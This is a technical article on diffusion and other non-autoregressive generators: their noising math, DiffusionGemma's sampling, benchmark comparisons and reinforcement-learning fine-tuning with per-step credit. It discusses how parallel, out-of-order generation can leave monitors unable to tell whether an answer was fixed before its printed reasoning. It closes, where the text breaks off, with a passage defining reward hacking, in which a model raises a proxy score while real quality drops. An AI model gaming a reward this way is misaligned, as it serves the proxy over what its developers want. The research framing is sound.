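# Alignment and Interpretability of Diffusion and Other Non-Autoregressive Generators

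## How diffusion generators differ from token-by-token models

A generative model learns from existing text, images or video and produces new examples of the same kind. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it, and never revise what they have written. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a finished output remains. Most image and video generators have worked this way for years. Since 2025, several language models have too, including LLaDA, Dream, Inception's Mercury and Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma.

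Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside them. For language models, both fields developed around token-by-token generation. Developers assume they can compute the exact probability of the text they reward, and monitors assume the model wrote its reasoning in the order they read it, from left to right. Diffusion models break these assumptions, though some break fewer than others.

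### Autoregressive generation

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a text $y$ of $L$ tokens by multiplying one conditional probability per position:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly for any distribution over texts. To generate text, the network takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler, the rule that turns predictions into the next state, picks one token and appends it, and the loop runs again on the longer text. Training doesn't need this loop because, as Dieleman (2026) points out in *Continuous diffusion language models*, the true earlier tokens are already there, so a transformer can learn from every position of a real text in parallel.

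A token-by-token model needs a full pass through the network for each token it generates. When the model serves one user, most of the time in each pass goes to moving weights from memory to the processor, while the arithmetic units sit idle. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents DiffusionGemma as a way to use those idle units to process 256 tokens at once for one user.

The other drawback of token-by-token generation is that early tokens cannot depend on later ones. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the DiffusionGemma Team asked Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the arithmetic to −25, and then had to append a correction.

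### Gaussian diffusion

Image diffusion begins with a corruption process that involves no learning. Take a clean image $x_0$, written as a long list of numbers, and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). As it rises, $a_t$ shrinks towards zero and $s_t$ grows, often with $a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$ so that the numbers keep roughly the same overall spread. The formula jumps straight to any noise level, which keeps training simple: pick an image, a noise level and some noise, build $x_t$, and have the network estimate the clean image. The training loss is a weighted squared error:

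$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert \hat{x}_0(x_t, t) - x_0 \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Many image models estimate the noise instead. Either estimate can be computed from the other using $\hat{\epsilon} = (x_t - a_t \hat{x}_0)/s_t$, so choosing between them amounts to choosing a different weight $w_t$.

A network that minimises squared error returns an average, the mean of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. At high noise levels that mean is a blur. This is why one pass is not enough, and why a denoising step goes only part of the way, from level $t$ to some lower level $u$, by recombining the two estimates:

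$$x_u = a_u \hat{x}_0 + s_u \hat{\epsilon}$$

The step above is the DDIM sampler, which is deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the whole trajectory (the series of states from initial noise to finished output). The DDPM sampler instead draws $x_u$ from a Gaussian distribution computed from $x_t$ and $\hat{x}_0$, which adds new randomness at every step. This randomness makes it natural to treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two samplers on a text model and found that DDIM was much better with few steps and equally good with many.

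With Gaussian noise, flow matching, another common recipe for image generators, is diffusion with a particular noise schedule, loss weight and prediction target. The network learns a velocity, the direction in which $x_t$ moves as $t$ changes. On the straight path $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, the velocity is $\epsilon - x_0$. Generation follows the estimated velocity from $t = 1$ back to $t = 0$ with steps $x_u = x_t + (u - t)\hat{v}$. Substituting $\hat{v} = \hat{\epsilon} - \hat{x}_0$ turns the step into $(1-u)\hat{x}_0 + u\hat{\epsilon}$, which is the DDIM step with $a_t = 1-t$ and $s_t = t$.

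### Corrupting text

Noise can change a pixel's value slightly, but a token is one entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or more, and no entry is a little noise away from another. Researchers have dealt with this either by corrupting the tokens directly or by adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. Dieleman dates the first discrete text diffusion models to 2021 and a wave of continuous ones to 2022. After 2023 almost all new work used discrete methods, possibly because one estimate had found a continuous model to be only a sixty-fourth as efficient to train as an autoregressive one. Work on continuous methods picked up again in 2026.

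LLaDA and Dream, released in 2025, use masked diffusion. Corruption replaces each token, independently and with probability $t$, by a mask symbol, and the network predicts the tokens behind the masks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,x_t^i = \text{mask}} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

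Generation starts from a row of masks. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and the sampler typically keeps the most confident predictions and leaves the other positions masked. Commitment, the point at which a token stops changing, normally happens as soon as the token replaces a mask.

The masked diffusion loss equals the expected loss of an autoregressive model that generates the tokens in a uniformly random order. If the sampler fills one mask per step, a masked diffusion model is an autoregressive model that selects the token order during sampling. It is no longer autoregressive when it fills several masks in the same step.

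DiffusionGemma swaps in random tokens instead of masks. With a vocabulary of size $V$, the corrupted token at position $i$ follows

$$P(x_t^i = v \mid x_0) = \kappa_t\,\mathbf{1}[v = x_0^i] + \frac{1-\kappa_t}{V}$$

where $\kappa_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. Nothing in the corrupted text marks which tokens are noise, so the network has to predict every position, the intact ones included, and the loss sums over all of them. Any token can later turn into any other, which gives the model room to fix mistakes. The price is legibility. *One Block Ahead* (2026), a paper on faster decoding for DiffusionGemma, notes that in masked diffusion the mask itself shows how far a block has got. A half-finished DiffusionGemma block is just 256 tokens, some of them settled and some of them random.

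Sigma, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter family that Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in October 2026, returns to Gaussian noise. Each token gets a learned embedding of 16 numbers on a unit sphere, and the formula for $x_t$ above applies to those embeddings unchanged. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* argues against this whole approach on the grounds that real tokens occupy a tiny fraction of a continuous space, so denoising tends to drift into empty regions, and rounding to the nearest token then yields incoherent text. To avoid this, Sigma's network outputs a probability for every token at every step and uses the probability-weighted average of their embeddings as the clean estimate, which therefore always stays within the region that real tokens span. Even so, the learned embeddings collapsed to about five effective dimensions until the team added a penalty that spreads them over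 the sphere.

### One DiffusionGemma generation

O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced the model on 10 June 2026. Google DeepMind made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, a network with 25.2 billion parameters of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The same weights do two jobs. As an encoder they read finished text from left to right, the way Gemma 4 does, and store the result in a cache. As a decoder they refine the canvas, the block of 256 positions that the model works on together. A generation runs like this:

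1. The encoder reads the prompt and fills the cache. The sampler fills the canvas with 256 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary.
2. The decoder makes one pass over the canvas. Attention is bidirectional, so every position can draw on every other position, later ones included, and on the cached prompt. The output is a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position, which the sampler sharpens with a temperature that falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the steps.
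3. At each position the model averages all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. This soft embedding, after a small feedforward network, becomes the self-conditioning vector, which the next step adds to the embedding of whatever token sits there.
4. The sampler draws a candidate token at every position and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is (zero means certainty). It accepts candidates from the lowest entropy upwards for as long as the entropies of those already accepted sum to no more than 0.1.
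5. Every other position gets a fresh random token.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, at most 48 times in all. They end early when the average entropy over the canvas is at or below 0.005 and the most likely token at every position matches that of the step before. The output is those most likely tokens.
7. The encoder reads the finished canvas into the cache, and a new random canvas begins.

The entropy budget is so strict that if every position had 99% probability on one token and 1% on another, the sampler would accept only two of the 256 positions. For it to accept twenty or more in one step, the predictions for most of those positions must be nearly certain. Random tokens replace the rejected guesses on the canvas, but the self-conditioning vectors carry those guesses into the next step, along with the alternatives and their weights. Whether anyone can interpret those vectors is a question for the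 work on intermediate states.

Accepted tokens are also provisional. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) points out that a later pass can revoke an acceptance when the position's entropy rises or its rank falls. On the arithmetic prompt where Gemma 4 erred, DiffusionGemma's early passes also favoured −1 for the answer. The next step moved to −15, and within five steps the model settled on −25 as the reasoning further along the canvas developed. The finished text shows −25 and a clean derivation.

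Five steps is fewer than usual. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a usual range of 12 to 16 in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. The number varies by task, from about 9 on grade-school arithmetic to 17 on competitive programming.

These short trajectories come more from training than from diffusion itself. After the first stage of fine-tuning, which was supervised, the model needed far more steps and kept improving up to 192 per canvas. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes this regime as roughly autoregressive in an arbitrary order. When the team limited the model to 48 steps, it often repeated the same tokens. A second stage combined reinforcement learning with training to reach good outputs in fewer steps, and it increased the number of tokens generated per pass from about 5 to nearly 20. So two DiffusionGemma checkpoints with the same architecture can differ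 considerably in how closely they resemble token-by-token models.

### Other non-autoregressive generators

MaskGIT, from 2022, applies masked generation to images. It represents an image as a grid of discrete tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest again. DiffusionGemma's rule for accepting tokens by confidence closely resembles this method. Edit-based and insertion-based text models instead build a text by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens, so its length can change during generation. A masked or random-token canvas has a fixed number of slots, so a late insertion means shifting everything after it. The Information Extraction and Synthesis Lab (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst studies edit-based and insertion-based models alongside masked diffusion.

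Distilled generators compress a long trajectory into one or a few steps. Developers train a student network to match the output distribution of a slower diffusion teacher. Yang and colleagues did this for Sigma, and with 8 passes per block of 32 tokens, the student matched the best 256-step sampler on one maths and one coding benchmark. In a separate set-up, a single pass from pure noise drafts all 32 tokens, and an autoregressive check then accepts or rejects them. A true one-step generator has no intermediate states between noise and output, so developers have nothing to steer or inspect between the two.

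### Where diffusion language models stand in late 2026

The clearest comparison comes from DiffusionGemma, because its weights can still generate left to right. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares both modes with the original Gemma 4 and three other diffusion models. The table below omits NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion 14B, which scored lowest of those three on these tests. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma wrote reasoning text before answering. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

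| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (autoregressive) | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma, autoregressive mode | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B (diffusion) | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Mercury 2, high effort (diffusion) | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

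The speeds are for one request at a time. The last two rows were measured on different hardware, and Gemma 4's speed includes the use of a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. DiffusionGemma's advantage depends on how many requests are processed at once. One pass over 256 positions takes about 3.2 times as long as a pass for one token but yields around 20 tokens, so DiffusionGemma generates text faster when the processor has spare capacity. At about 32 or more simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model produces more text in total.

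In the middle rows, DiffusionGemma scores 19 points below Gemma 4 on AIME, but it recovers 15 of those points when the same weights decode from left to right. On LiveCodeBench, it recovers only 2 of 8 points. Some of the loss therefore comes from parallel decoding and some from the fine-tuning that changed the weights, in proportions that vary by task. The comparison between decoding modes is slightly confounded, because the model writes about a quarter less text in diffusion mode, and longer reasoning usually helps.

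Commercial diffusion models now compete with autoregressive models built for speed. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3, a model more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, on 19 October 2026. It generates 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic, across a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster. Its predecessor generates 770 tokens per second, against a median of 109 for comparable models, and has an intelligence score of 12, against a median of 13, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5*.

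Sigma shows that a diffusion model can match the quality of an autoregressive one, though its best scores come without a speed advantage. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 71.2 over six maths and coding benchmarks, against 69.8 for the autoregressive model it started from, 58.7 for Dream and 41.8 for LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter version. The models differ in training data and starting weights, so Sigma's lead over Dream and LLaDA cannot be attributed to continuous noise alone. To reach 71.2, Sigma uses 256 steps for each block of 32 tokens, or eight passes per token, while an autoregressive model needs one.

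Training a diffusion model from scratch still takes more compute than training an autoregressive one. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 small models to measure how much more compute diffusion needs to match an autoregressive model's likelihood. A masked model that works on the full sequence needed 17.8 times as much under the usual bound, and 12.8 times as much when scored in the order it actually decodes. Splitting the text into blocks and using an architecture that needs less compute reduced the figure to 7.8 times at 32 tokens per block and 3.0 times at 4. The gap narrows as the blocks shrink because the model becomes more autoregressive. The extra compute also helps explain why DiffusionGemma and Sigma both began from autoregressive weights. This complicates every comparison of behaviour, since a diffusion model may well have inherited the trait in question from those weights.

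### Four structural differences

Autoregressive models can correct themselves only by writing more, so the mistake and the correction both stay in the text. Diffusion models can overwrite a mistake during denoising, but they differ in how much they can revise. Image diffusion models and Sigma update every part of the current image or block at every step. DiffusionGemma can replace any token within its current canvas, but earlier canvases can no longer change. Masked models such as LLaDA hardly revise anything with their standard samplers.

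Diffusion generators all predict in parallel. Each step computes every position from the same corrupted state, so when a discrete model samples several tokens at once, it samples each one without conditioning on the others. This causes the errors specific to parallel sampling, which matter most when training uses a reward. Parallel prediction also deprives the model of a simple formula for the probability of its output. An autoregressive model computes that probability exactly by multiplying $L$ numbers, whereas a diffusion model usually has only a bound or an estimate.

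The states between steps may also be continuous. In an autoregressive language model, a long chain of serial computation has to pass through tokens that a person can read. Masked diffusion partly keeps this property, since its states consist of tokens and masks. DiffusionGemma passes 256 vectors between steps alongside the tokens, and Sigma's state within a block consists only of vectors. An image model's intermediate states are also numbers, though a decoder can turn its current estimate into a picture.

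Finally, a diffusion model can generate text in a different order from the one in which people read it. Engels and colleagues observed that DiffusionGemma, when asked for a Python function, often settles the core loop before the variable initialisations above it. Block-by-block generation limits this effect. Reasoning that runs over many canvases still develops from left to right, one 256-token canvas at a time, and Sigma's blocks are only 32 tokens long. Within a block, though, a token's position no longer shows when the model settled it, so the model may have settled an answer before the reasoning printed above it.

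## Denoising treated as a sequence of decisions

Developers often want to train a generator to improve a score, such as how well an image matches its prompt. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. The model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Computing the update requires the probability of each choice, but nobody can compute the exact probability of a diffusion model's finished image. Treating each denoising step as a separate decision avoids this problem.

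### The decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard description of a sequence of decisions. At each step an agent is in some state and takes an action. The policy gives the probability of each action in that state, a transition rule gives the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. "Markov" means the current state holds everything from the past that affects what comes next. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

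*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) mapped denoising onto this structure. The table compares this mapping with the one for token generation. Here $c$ is the prompt, and $t$ counts denoising steps from $T$ (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished output).

| Element | Denoising | Token generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt, step and current sample: $(c, t, x_t)$ | Prompt and tokens so far: $(c, y_{<i})$ |
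| Action | The next, less noisy sample $x_{t-1}$ | The next token $y_i$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ | $p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c)$ |
| Transition | The action becomes the new sample | The token joins the text |
| Start | Random noise $x_T$ | The prompt alone |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ after the last step, 0 before | $r(y, c)$ after the last token, 0 before |

Both transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness after the initial state comes from the policy. "Decision" means only a random draw whose probability depends on the model's weights $\theta$; it doesn't imply that the model plans. The state also has to be complete, so for DiffusionGemma it would need to include the self-conditioning vectors as well as the tokens.

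### Why single steps help

An autoregressive model can reach a given text by only one path, but a diffusion model can reach the same image through endlessly many trajectories. The probability of the image is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

Nobody can evaluate this integral for a large network. Each factor inside it is easy, though. With a random sampler such as DDPM, a step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and whose variance $\sigma_t^2$ is fixed in advance, so its log-probability is exact:

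$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Reward-weighted regression instead treats the whole image as one action. It generates images, weights them by reward and retrains the model on them with the ordinary denoising loss, which is only a bound on the image's log-probability. Black and colleagues compared it with the step-by-step method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three rewards: small file size, large file size and a predicted aesthetic rating. For the same number of reward evaluations, the step-by-step method scored higher on all three.

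### The policy gradient

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward over trajectories, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0, c)]$. Its gradient tells the developer how to change the weights. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the expectation becomes an expectation that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_0, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) \,\big]$$

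The log of a product is a sum, and the starting noise $p(x_T)$ doesn't depend on the weights. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

The formula no longer contains the integral over trajectories and does not require the reward's gradient. The reward can therefore be a file size, an object count or a human rating.

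A one-dimensional example with two steps shows the arithmetic. Each step draws from a Gaussian with mean $x_t/2 + \theta$ and variance 0.25, where $\theta$ is the only weight and starts at 0. The reward is the final sample, $r = x_0$. For each step, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is the sample minus the mean, divided by 0.25. Two trajectories start from $x_2 = 0.8$, so the first step has a mean of 0.4 in both.

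| | $x_1$ | $x_0$ (the reward) | Early-step gradient | Late-step gradient | Reward × sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.6 − 0.4)/0.25 = 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.3)/0.25 = 2.0 | 2.24 |
| Trajectory B | 0.2 | 0.7 | (0.2 − 0.4)/0.25 = −0.8 | (0.7 − 0.1)/0.25 = 2.4 | 1.12 |

The two estimates average 1.68, so the update raises $\theta$. The exact gradient is 1.5, because the mean of $x_0$ is $x_2/4 + 1.5\,\theta$. The late step adds $\theta$, and the early step adds $\theta/2$ because the late step halves its contribution. The average of the two samples is close to the exact gradient by luck. With many steps and a network of billions of weights, this estimator is very noisy, and most later work tries to reduce the noise.

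### From DDPO to Flow-GRPO

Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). One version uses the formula above and discards each batch of trajectories after a single update. A better version reuses the batch for several updates. It multiplies each step's term by $\rho_t$, the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it, and clips this ratio to limit the size of each update. Training on many prompts at once also helped with prompts that the original model always failed. For example, Stable Diffusion never produced a dolphin riding a bike, so there was nothing to reward on that prompt alone, but improvements on other animals carried over to it.

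Also in May 2023, Fan, Watkins and colleagues derived the same gradient in *DPOK* and trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. They added a KL penalty on the images, but could compute only an upper bound on it, summed over the denoising steps.

Current methods mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from language-model training. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ outputs, and the update uses each output's advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

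$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every denoising step in trajectory $i$ contributes to the objective the smaller of $\rho_t A_i$ and its clipped version, minus a KL penalty. Comparing outputs for the same prompt removes the effect of prompt difficulty and avoids the need for a second network to predict the expected reward.

Flow-matching models cannot use this directly, because their usual sampler is deterministic. A step then has no spread of probability to differentiate, and the model never tries alternatives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by making the sampler random. With $t$ again as a noise level between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ as the step size and $\xi$ as fresh Gaussian noise, the new step is

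$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\left(\hat{v} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{\epsilon}\right) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi$$

Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ recovers the ordinary flow step. Otherwise the sampler removes some extra predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ and replaces it with fresh noise. For small steps, the amounts removed and added leave the overall distribution at every noise level unchanged, so developers can train with the random sampler and deploy with the deterministic one.

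Liu and colleagues set the amount of randomness with a multiplier $a$ on $\sigma_t$. The reward rose slowly at $a = 0.1$ and much faster at 0.7, but going to 1.0 gave no further improvement. Still more noise ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero. Training also worked with rough samples made in 10 steps instead of 40, which made it more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The finished model still used 40 steps.

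With these settings, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The training reward used the same kind of automatic checks and prompts as GenEval, so the 95% mostly measures success at the trained task. On object types absent from training, the score rose from 64% to 90%. After training on two to four objects, accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

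An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026) extended the same method from still images to video in *VGGRPO*. They rewarded smooth camera motion and consistent geometry, and computed these rewards on the compressed representation to avoid decoding every frame. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids randomising the sampler, and *V-GRPO* (2026) offers another alternative by returning to likelihood bounds in place of step probabilities, this time inside the group-relative objective. Treating denoising as a decision process is therefore convenient, but not required, for training a diffusion model on rewards.

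### Backpropagating the reward

If the reward is a neural network, developers can differentiate it. A Gaussian step computes $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \sigma_t\xi$, so with the noise $\xi$ held fixed, the next sample varies smoothly with the weights. The finished image therefore does too, and developers can use the chain rule to backpropagate the gradient of the reward through every step.

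In the two-step example, $x_0$ equals $x_2/4 + 1.5\,\theta$ plus noise. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives exactly 1.5 from a single trajectory, whereas the policy gradient gave 2.24 and 1.12. This exactness depends on the reward being linear. Backpropagation still generally gets more information from each sample, because the reward model's gradient shows how to change the image to increase the reward, while the policy gradient uses only the reward's value.

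Backpropagating through the whole denoising process takes a lot of memory, because the network's intermediate values must be stored for every pass, and an image takes dozens of passes. Fan and colleagues chose the policy gradient for this reason, and because long chains can make gradients numerically unstable. Developers can save memory by backpropagating through only the last few steps, but then the gradient leaves out the weights' effect on earlier steps.

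In an ordinary language model, backpropagating the reward to the weights fails at the sampled token. The sampler in effect compares a random number with the cumulative probabilities of the vocabulary and picks the token whose range contains it. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the token unchanged and occasionally switches it to another. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches, so no useful gradient gets through. Replacing the token with a weighted average of embeddings restores the gradient, but the reward model then receives mixtures that never occur in real text.

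Sampling discrete tokens blocks the gradient, whatever the order of generation. LLaDA and DiffusionGemma sample tokens at each step, so they have this problem too. Sigma's state stays continuous within a block, so a gradient could pass through its denoising steps, at least up to the point where the model rounds embeddings to tokens.

### One reward for many steps

A reward given only at the end of a trajectory doesn't show which steps contributed to it. DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every step the same credit. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in this uniform credit.

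One problem with giving every denoising step equal credit is that the steps do different things. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse structure, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so layout emerges from the noise first and fine texture last. Equal credit treats the step that places an object the same as the step that sharpens its edge.

Uniform credit also rewards mistakes that later steps repair. Savani and colleagues show two trajectories for one prompt that both end with a score of about 0.90, though each dropped sharply along the way. Trajectory B in the worked example also drops and then recovers. Its early draw of 0.2 was below the mean of 0.4 and lowered the expected result, but the final reward of 0.7 still reinforces that draw. Group-relative scoring can also penalize helpful steps. It converts the rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 into advantages of +1 and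 −1, so B's late step, the most helpful draw in either trajectory, receives −1.

These errors average out over enough samples because uniform credit gives the right gradient in expectation, which in the example is 0.5 for the early step and 1 for the late one. However, uniform credit adds variance, so training takes longer. Claims that it teaches the model bad steps are true of individual updates but much weaker for long training runs.

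Diffusion models allow a remedy that takes little computation, because they can estimate the finished image from any intermediate state. Savani and colleagues completed each $x_t$ with five deterministic steps, scored the resulting image, and credited each step with the change in score. In the worked example, the predicted score starts at 0.2. Trajectory A raises it by 0.1 and then 0.5, while B lowers it by 0.1 and then raises it by 0.6. B's early mistake now gets negative credit and its recovery gets positive credit. Over a trajectory, the changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the overall goal stays the same.

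They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 10 denoising steps. The reward rose faster than with Flow-GRPO in all four combinations of reward and prompts and ended higher in three. The gain in final quality was small. When they trained on PickScore, a model of human preferences, GenEval accuracy with guidance reached 0.71, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Both methods scored 0.60 without guidance.

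How to scale the step credits remains unsettled. Savani and colleagues normalised them across all steps together, which keeps the large early changes large, and found that normalising each step separately slowed training. *DenseGRPO* (2026) uses almost the same credits but normalises each step separately. Another way to assign credit is to branch the trajectories into a search tree and compare outputs that share a beginning, which shows what the later steps contributed. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), one such method, TreeGRPO, trained 2.4 times as fast with no loss of alignment quality.

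### Training only some of the steps

Developers can also leave some steps out of training. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaScope, an add-on that chooses a range of steps to train on for each prompt. At every step, it estimates the finished image and uses the image-text model CLIP to measure how well the estimate matches the prompt. Training begins once the step-to-step change in this match has steadied, and stops once the change in reward has steadied too. On average, AdaScope trained from about step 5 to step 32.

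Yan and colleagues added it to four existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with simple prompts about animals, and measured the hours needed to reach a fixed score.

| Method | PickScore 22, alone | PickScore 22, with AdaScope | Aesthetic score 7, alone | Aesthetic score 7, with AdaScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 13.2 | 5.37 | 12.3 | 5.16 |
| DPOK | 14.0 | 6.76 | 14.8 | 6.98 |
| D3PO | 15.9 | 9.07 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
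| TDPO | 12.7 | 7.14 | 9.45 | 4.37 |

AdaScope cuts training time by 31% to 59%. For DDPO on PickScore, each batch took 42% less time because the update covered fewer steps, and training needed about 30% fewer batches. The drop in batches is better evidence for the theory behind AdaScope, since skipping any steps would shorten a batch. A fixed range from step 5 to step 32 took slightly less time per batch than AdaScope's adaptive range, but the model learned less well. On the larger SDXL model, AdaScope's advantage over other methods was smaller.

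Other researchers chose different steps to train. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) trains only the first 40% of denoising steps, on the grounds that these determine the image's structure. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which generates speech, adds randomness only within a window of early steps and trains only those. In robot control, *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) found that training the last few steps is often enough.

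The image results conflict less than they seem to, because AdaScope skips only about the first five steps and its range overlaps with the first 40%. Savani and colleagues also found the largest changes in reward early, but they used only 10 steps, so each one covers much more of the denoising than an AdaScope step. Robot actions have no layout and texture to settle in turn, so there is little reason to expect the same steps to matter for them.

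Training sometimes skips steps only to save memory. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a text diffusion method that trains on a random subset of steps at each update, because the memory needed to store activations grows with the number of steps. Choosing the subset uniformly at random still trains every step over many updates, whereas using a fixed range never directly trains the steps outside it.

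Instead of skipping steps, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, gave each stage of denoising its own reward. Their method, stage-guided per-step optimisation, finds the boundaries between stages from the signal-to-noise ratio and from changes in the CLIP match:

- **Early stage:** the reward is the squared distance from the initial noise, scaled by the signal-to-noise ratio. It pushes the model to leave the noise quickly.
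- **Middle stage:** the reward is the final preference score plus an exploration term. That term favours large changes in the predicted image when they improve the match with the prompt, and penalises them when they worsen it.
- **Late stage:** the reward falls as the predicted image moves away from what the original model produces for the same prompt.

In their ablation, the baseline took 10.41 hours to reach a PickScore of 22.2. The middle-stage reward alone cut this to 8.95 hours, the early and middle rewards together to 6.81, and all three to 6.59. The late-stage reward saved little time but made the images match the prompt better.

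This design changes the training objective as well as how credit is divided among steps, because the stage rewards, unlike Savani and colleagues' step credits, don't add up to the final score. The early reward doesn't depend on the prompt, and the late one keeps the model near its starting point, much like a KL penalty. The full method's gains in image quality may therefore come from that constraint as much as from better credit for individual steps.

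### What token-level training shares

Language models have the same credit assignment problem, often with far more decisions. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a response, which may have thousands of tokens, while Flow-GRPO gives it to each of 10 denoising steps. Rewarding a correct answer also reinforces reasoning mistakes that the model later fixed, just as rewarding a good image reinforces a bad early step. Both methods also have noisy gradients and need to clip updates.

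Some remedies work better for diffusion than for language models. An image model can estimate its finished output from any step with little computation, whereas judging a partial response from a language model requires generating the rest of it, usually several times. Denoising steps also have fairly stable roles from one image to the next, so a rule such as "skip the first five" makes sense for them, while the fortieth token has no fixed role across texts.

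Only deterministic samplers need to be randomised. Language models already make random choices when they sample tokens. The harder problem for diffusion language models is that the probability of the whole response is unavailable, so developers usually estimate it.

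## Reward hacking in image and video diffusion models

Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward (the score being optimised) but makes the outcome people wanted worse. It can happen because no score captures everything people want from an image. For example, an object detector can check whether a picture contains two dogs, but not whether the picture looks good. A model trained on the detector's score may get better at producing detectable dogs while its pictures get worse.

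### A formal definition

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, define hacking by comparing a trained model with the one it started from. Write $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy reward, $R$ for the true reward, and $J(\pi, R)$ for the average of $R$ over the images that model $\pi$ generates. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reward training. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

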